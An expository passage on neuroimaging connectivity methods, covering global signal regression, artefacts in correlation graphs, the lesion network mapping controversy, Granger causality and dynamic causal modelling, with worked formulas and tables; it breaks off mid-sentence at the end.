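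$$z_i(t) = x_i(t) - b_i\,g(t), \qquad b_i = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(x_i, g)}{\mathrm{var}(g)}$$

Since *g* is the average of the $x_i$, the average of the $b_i$ is cov(*g*, *g*)/var(*g*), which is 1. The regions' signals add up to $M g(t)$, and the regression subtracts exactly $M g(t)$ in total, so the remainders sum to zero at every moment. If we multiply that sum by $z_j(t)$ and average over time, we get

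$$\sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{cov}(z_i, z_j) = -\mathrm{var}(z_j)$$

Each region's covariances with the others must add up to the negative of its own variance, so some of them must be negative, whatever the brain was doing.

If three independent signals *a*, *b* and *c* each have variance 1, every regression coefficient $b_i$ is 1. The regression therefore turns *a* into *a* − (*a* + *b* + *c*)/3, and likewise for the others. Each remainder has variance 2/3 and each pair of remainders has covariance −1/3, so every correlation is exactly −0.5, even though the original signals were independent.

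With 100 independent regions, the same calculation gives correlations of only about −0.01, because each region's negative total is spread across 99 others. But the problem persists in a real brain, because brain regions aren't independent. Suppose that the 100 regions form two unrelated networks of 50, and that each region's signal is the sum of a component common to its network and one of its own, with equal variances. After global signal regression, two regions from different networks correlate at −0.34.

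### The dispute over opposed networks

This algebra became important because of a 2005 paper by Fox and colleagues, who reported that the resting brain is organised into two networks with opposite fluctuations, the default network and the task-positive network. Regions in the task-positive network become more active when people concentrate on a task. The finding was appealing because activity in the two networks also changes in opposite directions during tasks. But Fox and colleagues had removed the global signal without examining how that affected the result.

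In 2009, Murphy and colleagues showed that global signal regression makes negative correlations mathematically unavoidable and advised against using it. Fox and colleagues confirmed the mathematics that same year but recommended the method in some cases, because it made specific networks easier to detect and improved the match between correlations and anatomy. They also argued that the regression could not have produced several features of the negatively correlated networks.

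The algebra does not dictate where the negative correlations fall or whether they fall in the same places in everyone, which is one argument that the opposed networks are real. The argument is not decisive, because the regression will make two large, unrelated networks look opposed in everyone if they occupy the same places in everyone's brain. Negative correlations that appear without the regression are better evidence. Murphy and Fox list several cases, including studies that corrected for physiological noise in other ways. In awake rats, activity in one well-studied pair of regions was negatively correlated with or without the regression, whereas under anaesthesia the negative correlation was absent even with it. But when researchers compared human fMRI with recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface, some of the negative correlations appeared only in the fMRI data after regression.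 Some of the opposition is probably real and some is probably not.

In 2012, Saad and colleagues raised a different objection, which concerned comparisons between groups. If $c_{ij}$ is the covariance of two regions before the regression, $s_i$ is the sum of region *i*'s covariances with all regions (including itself), and *S* is the sum of all the $s_i$, then the covariance after the regression is

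$$c_{ij} - \frac{s_i s_j}{S}$$

The regression thus subtracts most from the regions that covary most with the rest of the brain. If two groups differ in one connection, *s* and *S* differ too, and the regression spreads the difference to other pairs. Saad and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated patches of brain tissue, but three regions of variance 1 are enough to show it. In the table below, the groups differ in only one correlation before the regression and in all three afterwards.

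| Pair of regions | Group A, before | Group B, before | Group A, after | Group B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.14 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.65 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.65 |

A researcher who saw only the last two columns would report that region 3 is abnormally connected in group B, although nothing about region 3 differs.

Gotts and colleagues looked for this effect in real data by comparing 31 young people with autism and 29 without, across nearly 1.8 million pairs of regions. With their preferred correction, which uses recordings of breathing and pulse, 5.7 percent of pairs correlated significantly more strongly in the control group and 1.0 percent in the autism group. With global signal regression instead, the figures were 3.2 and 3.8 percent, so the autism group now had more of the stronger correlations. Chance alone would produce about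 2.5 percent in each direction. They also applied the formula above to the data from before the regression, and it predicted about 95 percent of the variation in the correlations after it.

This is strong evidence that the regression can change a study's conclusion, but not that the other conclusion is right. With neither correction, the figures were 1.9 and 1.6 percent, which doesn't suggest a difference in either direction. The finding of weaker connectivity in autism therefore also depended on a correction. A second alternative to the regression supports the finding, with a similar result of 6.1 and 1.9 percent. This method leaves each person's scan unchanged and adjusts for the person's average correlation only when comparing the groups.

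Murphy and Fox, who had been on opposite sides in 2009, wrote their 2017 paper together. They agree that the regression forces some correlations to be negative, that it is hard to test which negative correlations in human data are artefacts, and that comparisons between groups need particular care. They argue that there is no single right way to process a scan, and that the correct method is the one that best predicts the feature of interest. They compare the problem to studying a pond on a windy day, where the ripples common to the whole surface show the wind's direction but must be subtracted to find where a pebble fell.

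That advice is sensible when researchers have something independent to predict, such as how a region will respond to a task. It helps less with a question like whether connectivity is weaker in autism, where the correlations themselves are being studied.

Fasoli, Coletta and colleagues (2026), in *Attractor dynamics of a whole-cortex network model*, simulated 34 regions of the mouse cortex using its known wiring. They fitted the model to correlations computed without global signal regression. When they applied the regression, the model's correlations, including negative ones between particular networks, still resembled those of real mice (the two sets correlated at 0.57). Fasoli and colleagues take this as a sign that the model captures how local and global activity interact. The result shows that wiring between cortical regions can generate global fluctuations without any artefact. It is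 a weaker test of the negative correlations, because the covariances before the regression determine those after it, so a model that roughly matches the first set is already more likely to match the second.

### Keeping or removing a shared component

Leaving the global signal in place also distorts the graph, because a signal shared by every region makes unrelated regions correlate. If the shared signal has the same variance as each region's own activity, the correlation between two such regions is 0.5. Hayasaka (2013), in *Functional connectivity networks with and without global signal correction*, analysed scans of ten people and found an average correlation of 0.086 without correction for the global signal and almost exactly zero with correction.

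Hayasaka kept only the strongest edges, and the graphs with and without the correction still differed. A shared signal that raised every correlation equally would not have caused this, because it would have left their order unchanged. Without the correction, regions along the gap between the brain's hemispheres became highly connected, while some near the white matter lost their links to the rest of the network.

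Global signal regression changes the correlations between 100 otherwise unrelated regions from 0.5 to −0.01, close to the correct value of zero, if an artefact of this kind affects them all equally. With the two unrelated networks and no artefact, it changes a correct correlation of zero to −0.34. Whether the regression helps depends on how the shared variation is distributed and where it comes from. Murphy and Fox consider the origin of this variation difficult, if not impossible, to determine from fMRI data alone.

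Recent studies have strengthened the arguments on both sides. *Global signal regression reduces connectivity patterns related to physiological signals* found that the method reduced these patterns without altering connectivity derived from scalp electrodes, which supports its use for studying neurons. But the signal it removes can also be informative. *Global cortical arousal effects in fMRI reveal brain markers* found that global components of the signal were related to people's anxiety. Welsh, Korponay and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic physiological “noise” in fMRI has clinical relevance*, found that the slow oscillation in the blood grew stronger when regular nicotine users abstained, and that it tracked the severity of their dependence. Researchers studying addiction would lose a real difference between patients if they removed this oscillation as noise, but if they kept it, they might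 mistake a difference in blood flow for one in neural connectivity.

More refined corrections still rest on assumptions. Erdoğan and colleagues shifted the global signal in time to match each voxel before subtracting it, which removed more variance and produced fewer spurious negative correlations. They note that the increase in variance removed is partly guaranteed, because choosing the best delay for each voxel can only improve the fit. Their method also assumes that the global signal consists mainly of oscillations in the blood, but Bolt and colleagues found that it also varies with the brain's electrical activity. Researchers who build correlation graphs from language models face a similar choice, since activations there have shared components too. If they keep a shared component, it counts as evidence of connectivity between every pair of activations that share it, but if they subtract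 it, they are assuming that it is irrelevant to their question.

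## Hubs and disease networks read from brain correlation graphs

A shared component distorts single edges, but researchers usually also measure properties of the whole graph, such as how tightly it clusters and which regions are its hubs. Some use the results to choose where to stimulate patients' brains. These measures suit graphs whose edges don't constrain each other, such as graphs of flights between airports, but each edge in a correlation graph limits the values the others can take.

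### Why correlation graphs have too many triangles

If region *x* correlates with both *y* and *z*, then the correlation between *y* and *z* must lie within

$$r_{xy}r_{xz} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{xy}^2)(1-r_{xz}^2)}$$

If brain region *x* correlates at 0.8 with both *y* and *z*, then *y* and *z* must correlate with each other at 0.28 or more, however the brain is wired. Flight networks have no such constraint, since an airport can have flights to two others that have none between them.

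When the correlations with *x* are weaker, the correlation between *y* and *z* is less constrained. If *x* correlates at 0.5 with both, the correlation between *y* and *z* can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. The midpoint of that range is 0.25, so *y* and *z* still tend to correlate. Suppose A drives B, B drives C and C drives D, and each of these pairs correlates at 0.8. If nothing else connects them, A and C correlate at 0.64, as do B and D, and A and D correlate at 0.51. A graph that draws an edge for every correlation above 0.5 then has all six possible edges and four triangles, although the wiring has only three connections and no triangles.

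Triangles matter because of a popular claim that the brain is a "small world", a graph with many triangles and a short path between any two nodes. Researchers usually measure triangles with the clustering coefficient, the share of pairs of a node's neighbours that are joined by an edge. They commonly compare it with its value in the null model that Sporns describes, which shuffles the edges but keeps each node's degree.

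Zalesky, Fornito and Bullmore showed in *On the use of correlation as a measure of network connectivity* (2012) that it is unfair to compare correlation graphs with random graphs made by shuffling their edges. Correlation inherently creates triangles, which make a graph more clustered, and shuffling destroys them. A correlation graph can therefore look like a small world even if the system behind it is not one. In the same year, Hlinka, Hartman and Paluš simulated systems with randomly placed connections and found small-world features in the resulting correlation graphs.

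Even pure noise produces excess triangles. Suppose a researcher makes 20 independent observations of unrelated regions and draws an edge wherever a correlation exceeds 0.3. Any two regions have about a 10 percent chance of an edge, but the chance rises to about 25 percent if both happen to correlate at 0.4 with the same third region. Two minutes of drifts as slow as those Biswal and colleagues recorded contain roughly 20 independent observations. A longer scan reduces the triangles that come from noise but not those that come from chains.

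Zalesky and colleagues proposed null models that have the triangles of a correlation graph built in, and these gave more conservative estimates of small-world structure. Switching to partial correlation does not solve the problem, since they found that it produces graphs that are less clustered than random ones. In a later review, *Null models in network neuroscience*, Váša and Mišić (2022) arrange null models from liberal ones, which control few properties of a network, to conservative ones, which reproduce several. In those terms, the shuffled graph is too liberal for testing whether a correlation graph is a small world. The brain may well be a small world, but its structural connectivity would give better evidence, because a triangle of fibre tracts requires three tracts.

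### Degree and the size of a community

A different problem with degree is that a node can score high just because its group is large. For example, a graph might have one group of 10 nodes and one of 40, with each node connected to every other node in its group and to none outside it. Nodes in the small group have degree 9 and nodes in the large group have degree 39, so by degree, all 40 members of the large group are the hubs. Yet deleting any one of them would leave the other 39 directly connected to each other.

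Brain graphs resemble this example because regions in the same functional system tend to correlate with one another. If the nodes are voxels, the size of a group is the volume of tissue it occupies. Several studies had ranked regions by degree and found hubs in the default network. Power and colleagues argued in *Evidence for Hubs in Human Functional Brain Networks* (2013) that these studies may have found parts of large systems rather than nodes that are critical to the network. The degree of a hub unit in a language model also depends on the size of the group it correlates with.

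One of their alternatives was the participation coefficient, which measures how evenly a node spreads its edges over the communities in the graph. If node *i* has $k_i$ edges, of which $k_{is}$ go to community *s*, then

$$P_i = 1 - \sum_s \left(\frac{k_{is}}{k_i}\right)^2$$

A node whose edges all stay within one community has a participation coefficient of zero. If one member of the small group gains edges to five nodes in the large group, it becomes the only route between the two groups. It has 14 edges, so it still ranks below every node in the large group by degree, but its participation coefficient is 0.46. The five large-group nodes it connects to score 0.05, and all the rest score zero.

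Power and colleagues also looked for places where several systems lie within a small volume of the brain. The two approaches pointed to similar regions, which differed from the hubs reported earlier. In 2014, Warren, Power and colleagues tested the proposal on 30 patients with localised brain damage. The 19 patients with damage to the newly proposed hubs had severe and widespread cognitive deficits, while the 11 with damage to high-degree locations had more limited ones. The groups were small and brain damage from illness is not randomly located, but the patients' deficits are evidence from outside the correlation graph.

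A high participation coefficient can be an artefact too. If a researcher defines a region that lies half in one network and half in another, its average signal mixes the two. If the two networks are unrelated and their signals equally strong, the region correlates at about 0.71 with each and looks like a bridge between them, even if no neuron in it connects the two. Such mixing is most likely where several networks lie close together.

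### From lesions to a disease network

In lesion network mapping, degree can determine the result even when researchers haven't chosen to rank regions by it. Researchers use this method to look for the brain network behind a symptom. The method is based on the observation that lesions (areas of local damage, such as those left by a stroke) in quite different places can cause the same symptom, perhaps because those places all belong to one network.

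To find this network, researchers use scans of healthy people, often about 1,000 of them. For each patient's lesion, they correlate the average signal at that location in the healthy brains with the signal everywhere else, which gives one map per lesion. They then average the maps or keep the voxels that connect to most of the lesions (for example, at least 75 percent). According to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*, Aaron Boes, Michael Fox and colleagues introduced the method in 2015, and more than 200 published studies and at least seven ongoing clinical trials rely on it.

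Martijn van den Heuvel, a neuroimaging researcher in Amsterdam, began to doubt lesion network mapping in December 2024. While using the method to study psychosis, he noticed that the published psychosis network looked like those for addiction and depression. The networks for migraine, insomnia and vertigo also looked much the same. The resulting critique, *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping* (van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues, 2026), attributes the resemblance to the method's arithmetic.

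Let *C* be the table of average correlations in the healthy brains, so that row *i* lists the correlations of region *i* with every region. If a patient's lesion covers region *i*, the patient's map is row *i*. If the lesion covers several regions, the map is the average of their rows. Write $m_{si}$ for the share of patient *s*'s lesion that lies in region *i*. The group's map then has the following value at region *r*, up to a constant:

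$$L_r = \sum_s \sum_i m_{si}\,C_{ir} = \sum_i n_i\,C_{ir}, \qquad n_i = \sum_s m_{si}$$

The patients affect the result only through $n_i$, the number of lesions in region $i$. If the lesions are spread evenly over the brain, $n_i is the same everywhere and $L_r$ is proportional to the degree of region $r$, which is the sum of its correlations and does not depend on the disease.

This derivation uses a simple average where the usual procedure runs a statistical test across the healthy people. Van den Heuvel and colleagues found that this makes little difference to the maps. For 100 real and 100 synthetic lesions, maps from the short formula and the standard software correlated at 0.96 on average. The formula took under 10 seconds for a set of 50 lesions, while the software took 10 to 12 hours.

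The lesions don't have to cover the whole brain for this to happen. Lesions scattered at random give a random sample of the rows of *C*, and the sample's average approaches the average of all the rows as the sample grows. In simulations by van den Heuvel and colleagues, the map from ten scattered lesions correlated with degree at more than 0.44. With 20 to 25 lesions, a typical number for such studies, the correlation exceeded 0.62.

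An example with four regions shows the problem. Suppose region 1 correlates at 0.6 with each of the others, which correlate at 0.2 with one another. One group of patients has lesions in regions 2 and 3, and another in region 4. For each group, the table shows the average of the correlation matrix rows for the lesioned regions, with each region's correlation with itself set to zero.

| Region | Map from lesions in 2 and 3 | Map from lesions in 4 | Average of all four rows |
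|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.25 |

The two groups share no lesion site, and no patient has a lesion in region 1. Yet both maps peak there, and they correlate with each other at 0.83. The shared peak arises only because region 1 correlates with everything, but a researcher might conclude that the two diseases share a network centred on it.

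### The published maps

Van den Heuvel and colleagues then examined 102 published maps from 72 studies and found that 78 of the maps had a statistically significant correlation with degree. The strength of the correlation varied widely, as the following examples show (the values for psychosis and amnesia are given without their sign).

| Published map | Correlation with degree |
|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.97 |
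| Addiction (three maps) | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Migraine | 0.70 |
| Neglect (failure to notice one side of space) | 0.70 |
| Disrupted sense of agency | 0.59 |
| Psychosis | 0.52 |
| Amnesia | 0.12 |

Nearby brain regions tend to be alike in many ways, as *The cellular correlates and adolescent reorganisation of cortical myelination networks* explains, so a map of a thousand regions contains far fewer than a thousand independent values. Two smooth maps can therefore easily correlate by chance. To allow for this when testing significance, a spatial null model generates random maps that are as smooth as the real one. The count of 78 comes from a test that rotates maps around the brain's surface. The count was 91 with BrainSMASH, a program that matches how quickly a map's values change with distance.

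Van den Heuvel and colleagues tested a map for a disrupted sense of agency, which was based on lesions in patients who felt that they did not control their own movements. They replaced these lesions with randomly placed ones 1,000 times, and the new maps had a median correlation of 0.84 with the original. A map made from 100 lesions in patients with assorted symptoms had a correlation of 0.93 with a map for recovery from addiction. When they kept the original lesions but shuffled the connections in the healthy brains, preserving each region's degree, the maps for neglect, addiction and disrupted agency still correlated with the originals at 0.66 to 0.75.

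Van den Heuvel and colleagues also tried to predict the maps from nine general properties of the healthy correlations, such as degree and membership in the main functional networks. These properties accounted for an average of 93 percent of the variance in the standard maps, and 79 percent in a variant that uses symptom scores. They infer that the maps contain no substantive information beyond these properties, but this doesn't follow, because maps can combine the same nine properties in different proportions. For example, a map that coincided with the visual network could be correct for visual deficits and would be wrong for amnesia, even though the nine properties would account for nearly all of its variance.

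The difference between maps is therefore a better measure of specificity. The 102 maps had an average absolute correlation of 0.40 with one another, and a typical map correlated above 0.6 with 24 of the others. The maps are much too similar for conditions as different as vertigo and schizophrenia, but they are far from identical.

In the variant with symptom scores, researchers correlate each region's connection to the lesions with the severity of the patients' symptoms, which amounts to weighting each patient's row by a standardised score. Standardised scores add up to zero, so whatever the rows have in common cancels out, including the average row. The resulting maps can still resemble degree, because a few broad patterns dominate *C* and the differences between its rows mostly follow them too. The strongest of these patterns correlates with degree at 0.82, and several published maps of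 this type had absolute correlations with it of between 0.77 and 0.89. Van den Heuvel and colleagues add that random symptom scores also produce predictable maps.

Correlations in healthy brains can also explain why some studies find opposite networks for opposite symptoms. About 47 percent of the connections in the dataset that van den Heuvel and colleagues used are negative, so lesions in two different networks will often yield maps that look like opposites. Some of this opposition may be an artefact, because researchers often remove the global signal from such scans, which forces some correlations to be negative.

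### The case for the method

Shan Siddiqi, a Harvard psychiatrist who has co-written more than 30 papers using the method, was one of the first to respond. He had started out with the same doubt in 2018, since every network comes from one set of healthy brains, but repeated attempts to break the method had failed, according to *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Askham, 2026). Siddiqi and Fox reanalysed their data with the help of statisticians, comparing the hypothesis that the maps are specific to diseases with the hypothesis that the method is mathematically flawed. *The methodological foundations of lesion network mapping remain sound*, which they posted in February 2026, concludes that the data support the first.

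Their main objection is that the critique leaves out specificity testing, in which researchers compare the lesions behind one symptom with lesions behind other symptoms. If both sets produce the same hub, the test does not treat that hub as specific to the symptom. In the four-region example, region 1 scores 0.6 in both groups, so the test would correctly find no difference there. Boes similarly told The Transmitter that convergence towards the typical brain was a known problem and that well-matched comparison groups can deal with it.

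Van den Heuvel and colleagues discussed specificity tests and called them largely redundant because a mixed set of comparison lesions reproduces degree. This seems too harsh, since degree is what a comparison should subtract. Their simulations are a better argument. They generated about 500,000 synthetic lesions, some of which overlapped, and applied the usual thresholds for both sensitivity and specificity. At an average overlap of 0.08, on a scale from zero (none) to one (complete), 10 percent of the lesion sets produced a significant network. The share was 64 percent at 0.16 and 97 percent above 0.25. So a set of lesions can pass the standard tests merely because some of them overlap.

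Fox conceded to Askham that the method's developers had never published a clear "methodological cookbook", which made it easy to miss the importance of specificity testing. Readers therefore cannot assume that all of the 200-odd studies did such tests well.

In *Null models for lesion network mapping* (2026), Andrew Zalesky and Robin Cash discuss robust null models as a way forward. Zalesky's 2012 paper had similarly called for better null models of correlation graphs. He and Cash also consider it clinically informative, rather than a defect, that the maps reproduce the brain's main networks. They have a stake in the question because both worked on a 2023 map of emotional processing in depression that correlated with degree at 0.74 in the critique.

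Suppose region A correlates at 0.6 with every place where a lesion could occur, while region B correlates at 0.5 with the sites of the patients' lesions and at 0.1 with most others. The ordinary map ranks A above B. But under a null model that places lesions at random, A would still score 0.6, while B would score not much more than 0.1. Only B therefore scores higher with the patients' lesions than with random ones.

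Van den Heuvel and colleagues have two objections to this solution. Their conceptual objection is that random lesions always produce similar maps, so they do not cover the range of alternatives that a valid test requires. This is not convincing, because a null model only has to show what happens when lesion location is unrelated to the symptom. If random lesions nearly always produce the same map, departures from it are easier to detect. In the variant with symptom scores, researchers can also shuffle the scores among the patients.

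Their other objection is empirical and stronger. When they compared 78 maps with maps from random synthetic lesions, 70 failed to reach even a liberal threshold of significance. Under a second null model, which shuffled the lesions but kept the same number in each major network, 71 of the 78 maps failed. This second test is very demanding, however, because the shuffled lesions hit each major network as often as the real ones. If a symptom arises from damage to a particular network, the test removes much of the effect that the method is meant to find.

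### A stricter test

In *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, posted in May, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied a null model similar to Zalesky and Cash's. They moved each lesion to a random place in the brain, preserving its size and shape. The moved lesions overlapped about as much as the originals, which answers the objection that overlap alone can produce a significant network. After repeating this 10,000 times, they kept only the voxels where the real map exceeded almost all of the random ones.

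| Lesion set | Number | What survived |
|---|---|---|
| Visual deficits | 40 | Visual cortex and the relay station that supplies it |
| Amnesia | 43 | Hippocampus and parts of the cingulate cortex |
| Stuttering | 20 | Putamen, a structure deep in the brain |
| Migraine | 11 | Nothing |
| Mixed symptoms | 100 | Nothing |
| Synthetic lesions | 100 | Nothing |

The surviving regions make sense, because the hippocampus is central to memory and other researchers have reported an altered putamen in people who stutter. Stuttering is the most informative case because van den Heuvel and colleagues found that its published map resembled those for addiction and migraine, yet a specific result remained after the test accounted for what random lesions would show. A map can therefore mostly reflect degree and still contain information about the symptom.

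The amnesia result is less of a contradiction than it seems, since that map correlated with degree at only 0.12 in the first place. About half of the amnesia lesions lay in the thalamus, and van den Heuvel and colleagues separately objected that the map from such a clustered set mainly shows whatever the lesion sites normally correlate with. The amnesia map passed the test of Cui and colleagues, which means that amnesia lesions tend to lie in places connected to the hippocampus, more than chance would predict. It doesn't show that losing those connections causes the amnesia. The migraine result doesn't prove that migraine has no network either. The migraine set consisted of 11 locations of reduced grey matter rather than lesions, and a test this strict could easily miss a real effect in so small a set.

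The test favours the method by assuming that lesions unrelated to a symptom would fall evenly over the brain. Real lesions do not, because strokes, for example, follow the blood vessels. Lesions behind any symptom might therefore differ from randomly placed ones for reasons unrelated to the symptom. The mixed set is somewhat reassuring because its lesions were real and nothing survived, but mixing ten conditions also dilutes whatever clustering each has. The main results also omit separate maps for addiction and neglect, whose published maps were close to degree, although Cui and colleagues had lesions for both and used them in the mixed set.

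Cui and colleagues propose a second step for separating related conditions, which uses regression to subtract what the maps have in common. They tried this on anosognosia, in which patients are unaware of their own disability. The maps for patients unaware of their paralysis and for patients unaware of their blindness shared a region that other studies link to bodily awareness. What remained after the subtraction lay mainly in the motor system for the first group and in the visual system for the second. This is plausible, but one would expect much of it anyway, since paralysis and blindness themselves result from damage to those systems.

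They also applied the method to brain activity during mental tasks, because lesions provide no known right answer to check against. From the places that other researchers had found active in language, movement and social tasks, the method recovered the language, motor and default networks. Maps for working memory tasks using words, faces and locations correlated with one another at 0.71 to 0.80 before the subtraction and at zero after it. The drop is partly built in because, as with global signal regression, removing a shared component makes the remainders less alike whether or not that component was noise. Better evidence is that the remainders matched independent maps for the terms "word", "face" and "spatial", though only weakly, with correlations of 0.33, 0.19 and 0.13.

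### What the maps can guide

Van den Heuvel told Askham that specificity testing cannot overcome the reliance on a single set of healthy connections. Váša thinks the critique raised important concerns but did not show that the maps contain no information about particular conditions. Janine Bijsterbosch, who reviewed the critique for the journal, posted a preprint with her colleagues in March in which symptom-based maps for unrelated conditions again converged. She suggests that the shared map may be interesting in itself.

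The convergence of the maps is not evidence that the disorders share a biological basis, because the formula would produce a shared map even if they had nothing in common. When van den Heuvel and colleagues replaced the healthy correlations with randomised or non-biological tables, the maps converged on the main patterns of those tables. The disorders might still share a basis, for example if damage to hubs contributes to many of them.

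Some newer studies use stricter controls. *A lesion-derived brain network of somatic symptoms for transdiagnostic individual application* (2026) compared the networks of 21 cases with those of 97 lesions that caused other symptoms, and separately with networks from random locations. But random locations are a fair comparison only if they overlap as much as the real lesions do.

Fox told The Transmitter that the most important test of a brain map is whether it helps patients. A trial can show whether stimulating a target works, but it can show that the map behind the target was specific to the disease only if it includes a comparison target, such as the one that random lesions would have suggested. If stimulating a high-degree region helped patients with many disorders, the benefit would not come from the maps being disease-specific. Another reason for caution is that, in a 2020 study Váša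 mentions to Askham, the method failed to predict patients' deficits after a stroke.

Even a perfectly specific map would not show which pathway produces a symptom, or whether doctors should activate or inhibit the target. Tsukazaki, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) point out both limits in *From Lesion Network Mapping in Humans to Causal Circuit Validation in Animals*, a review from the end of October. A lesion is an intervention on the brain, but the link from the lesion to the rest of the network comes from correlations in other people. The review therefore proposes treating the maps as a source of candidate circuits, which researchers would switch on and off in animals before testing them in patients.

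## Methods that infer direction and cause from brain recordings

A doctor who wants to stop a seizure needs to know where it starts, but a correlation between two regions is the same in both directions. Neuroscientists have two main ways of estimating direction without intervening on the brain. Granger causality tests whether one region's past activity helps predict another's. Dynamic causal modelling compares how well several proposed circuits account for the data.

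### Granger causality

The economist Clive Granger developed the first method, Granger causality, from an idea of the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2018), in *Solved problems for Granger causality in neuroscience*, give its two premises: a cause comes before its effect, and it contains information about the effect that no other variable does. So *x* "Granger-causes" *y* if adding the past of *x* improves a prediction of *y* already based on the past of *y* and of any other recorded variables.

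The usual test compares two regressions. The first predicts *y* from its own past alone, and the second adds the past of *x*:

$$y_t = \sum_k a_k\,y_{t-k} + r_t, \qquad y_t = \sum_k a'_k\,y_{t-k} + \sum_k b_k\,x_{t-k} + e_t$$

The measure is the log ratio of the variances of the two prediction errors:

$$F_{x \to y} = \ln \frac{\mathrm{var}(r)}{\mathrm{var}(e)}$$

*F* is zero if the past of *x* adds nothing to the prediction of *y*, and it can differ between the two directions. Suppose *x* is pure noise, and *y* at each step is half the previous value of *x* plus its own noise, where both noises have variance 1. The past of *y* doesn't help predict *y*, so the prediction error has variance 1.25 without *x* and 1 with it, and *F* is ln 1.25, or about 0.22. In the other direction *F* is zero, because nothing predicts *x*.

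A hidden common cause can still mislead the test if it reaches *x* a moment before *y*.

### When the blood responds at different speeds

In fMRI, the order of events in the blood may differ from the order of events in the neurons. The table below uses the same *x* and *y*, with *x* driving *y* in every row.

| What the researcher records | *F* from *x* to *y* | *F* from *y* to *x* |
|---|---|---|
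| Neural activity | 0.22 | 0 |
| A blood signal that lags by three steps in *x* and one step in *y* | 0 | 0.22 |
| Neural activity, but only at every second step | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, *y*'s blood signal reflects each value of *x* one step before *x*'s own blood signal does, so the apparent direction reverses completely. In the third row, the apparent influence disappears because each recorded value of *y* depends on a value of *x* that nobody recorded.

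David, Guillemain and colleagues (2008), in *Identifying Neural Drivers with Functional MRI*, found such a reversal in real brains. They scanned rats with a form of epilepsy whose seizures start in a part of the cortex that processes touch. Electrodes inside the brain confirmed that spikes peaked in the touch cortex first, on average 5.5 milliseconds before the thalamus and 10 milliseconds before the striatum. But the touch cortex also had the slowest blood response, about 21 seconds wide at half its height, compared with 8.5 seconds in the striatum and 7 in the thalamus.

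When Granger causality was applied to the raw fMRI signals, the striatum appeared to be the driver. Its apparent influence on the touch cortex was highly significant (p < 0.001), so the significance test did not reveal the mistake. David and colleagues then estimated each region's blood response and removed its effect, a step called deconvolution. When the test was repeated, the touch cortex appeared to be the driver instead. The results also suggested that the striatum drove the thalamus, but this was only just significant (p = 0.046), and the electrode recordings showed no consistent direction between those two regions.

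This result seems to conflict with Seth, Chorley and Barnett (2013), who showed in theory and in simulations that Granger causality withstands many differences in the blood response, including in its time to peak. It does so because a response that starts immediately but peaks late still contains traces of the latest neural activity, and a regression on enough past values can recover them. A pure delay, as in the table, leaves no such traces. Recovering the traces also requires frequent measurements with little noise, whereas an fMRI scanner typically takes an image every second or two. Seth and colleagues found that slow sampling undermines the method, so their result is reassuring about the blood response in principle but much less so about ordinary scans.

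Wen, Rangarajan and Ding (2013), in *Is Granger Causality a Viable Technique for Analyzing fMRI Data?*, consider the common case where researchers only want to know whether Granger causality changes between two conditions, or between patients and healthy people. The fMRI measure then doesn't have to equal the neural one, as long as the two rise and fall together. But a difference between groups could also come from their blood vessels. In the epileptic rats, the slow response of the touch cortex was itself abnormal.

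### The dispute over what Granger causality measures

In 2017, Patrick Stokes and Patrick Purdon published two objections that don't depend on blood flow. The first is statistical and applies when analysts fit the regressions with and without *x* separately, as many do. Even when a regression on a few past values describes the full set of regions, it generally doesn't describe a subset of them. The regression without *x* therefore fits badly, and the estimates of *F* are biased and erratic.

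Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2017), in *Solved problems and remaining challenges for Granger causality analysis in neuroscience*, replied that other researchers had already solved this problem by fitting only the full regression and deriving the smaller one from it mathematically. When they applied this method to 10,000 simulated time series from one of Stokes and Purdon's three-region examples, the exaggerated bias and variance disappeared. *On the interpretability and computational reliability of frequency-domain Granger causality*, another response, repeated the original simulations with updated methods and found that the problems shrank or vanished. Stokes and Purdon (2017), in *In reply to Faes et al. and Barnett et al*, conceded the point but added that many analysts still use separate fits, probably unaware of the danger.

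The second objection was that Granger causality ignores the dynamics of the region that receives the influence. We can see this by letting *y* depend on its own past as well:

$$y_t = b\,y_{t-1} + 0.5\,x_{t-1} + \text{noise}$$

If *b* is zero, this is the earlier example. If *b* is −0.9, *y* tends to change sign at every step, so it oscillates, and its variance is about five times larger. *F* is 0.22 in both cases because both regressions already include the past of *y*, so *F* doesn't help explain why *y* oscillates. Stokes and Purdon consider this a serious flaw, since neuroscientists usually want to find the mechanism behind an effect, and the effect is often an oscillation.

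Barnett and colleagues accept that *F* has this property but deny that it is a flaw. They say Granger causality measures "directed information flow", not a physical mechanism. For normally distributed signals, it is equivalent to transfer entropy, which measures how much the past of one signal reduces uncertainty about the next value of another. They therefore classify Granger causality as directed functional connectivity and leave effective connectivity to other methods.

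The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because neither believes Granger causality reveals a mechanism. Barnett and colleagues are right about what the measure is. But Stokes and Purdon expect investigators to interpret "information flow" as mechanism anyway, and the name "causality" makes this likely. Mehler and Kording list "improvement in predictive power" among the more precise terms researchers could use instead.

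### Dynamic causal modelling

Dynamic causal modelling (DCM), which Friston and two colleagues introduced in 2003, is meant to estimate effective connectivity. The researcher writes down a model of how neural activity in a few regions changes over time:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \Big(A + \sum_j u_j B^{(j)}\Big)z + Cu$$

Here *z* lists the activity of the regions and *u* lists the experimental inputs, such as whether a picture is on the screen. The table *A* shows how strongly each region influences each other region without input. Each table $B^{(j)}$ shows how input *j* changes those influences, and *C* shows the direct effect of each input on each region.

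*Construction of functional brain connectivity networks from fMRI data* (Almpanis and Siettos, 2020) uses a dataset on attention and visual motion that many DCM studies have analysed. In a model of such an experiment, *C* might specify that the moving picture drives the first visual area. *A* might set that area's influence on a region that processes motion at 0.4, and *B* might add 0.2 whenever the person pays attention, raising the influence to 0.6.

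The scanner does not record *z*, so DCM adds a model of the blood supply for each region. Its first two equations are

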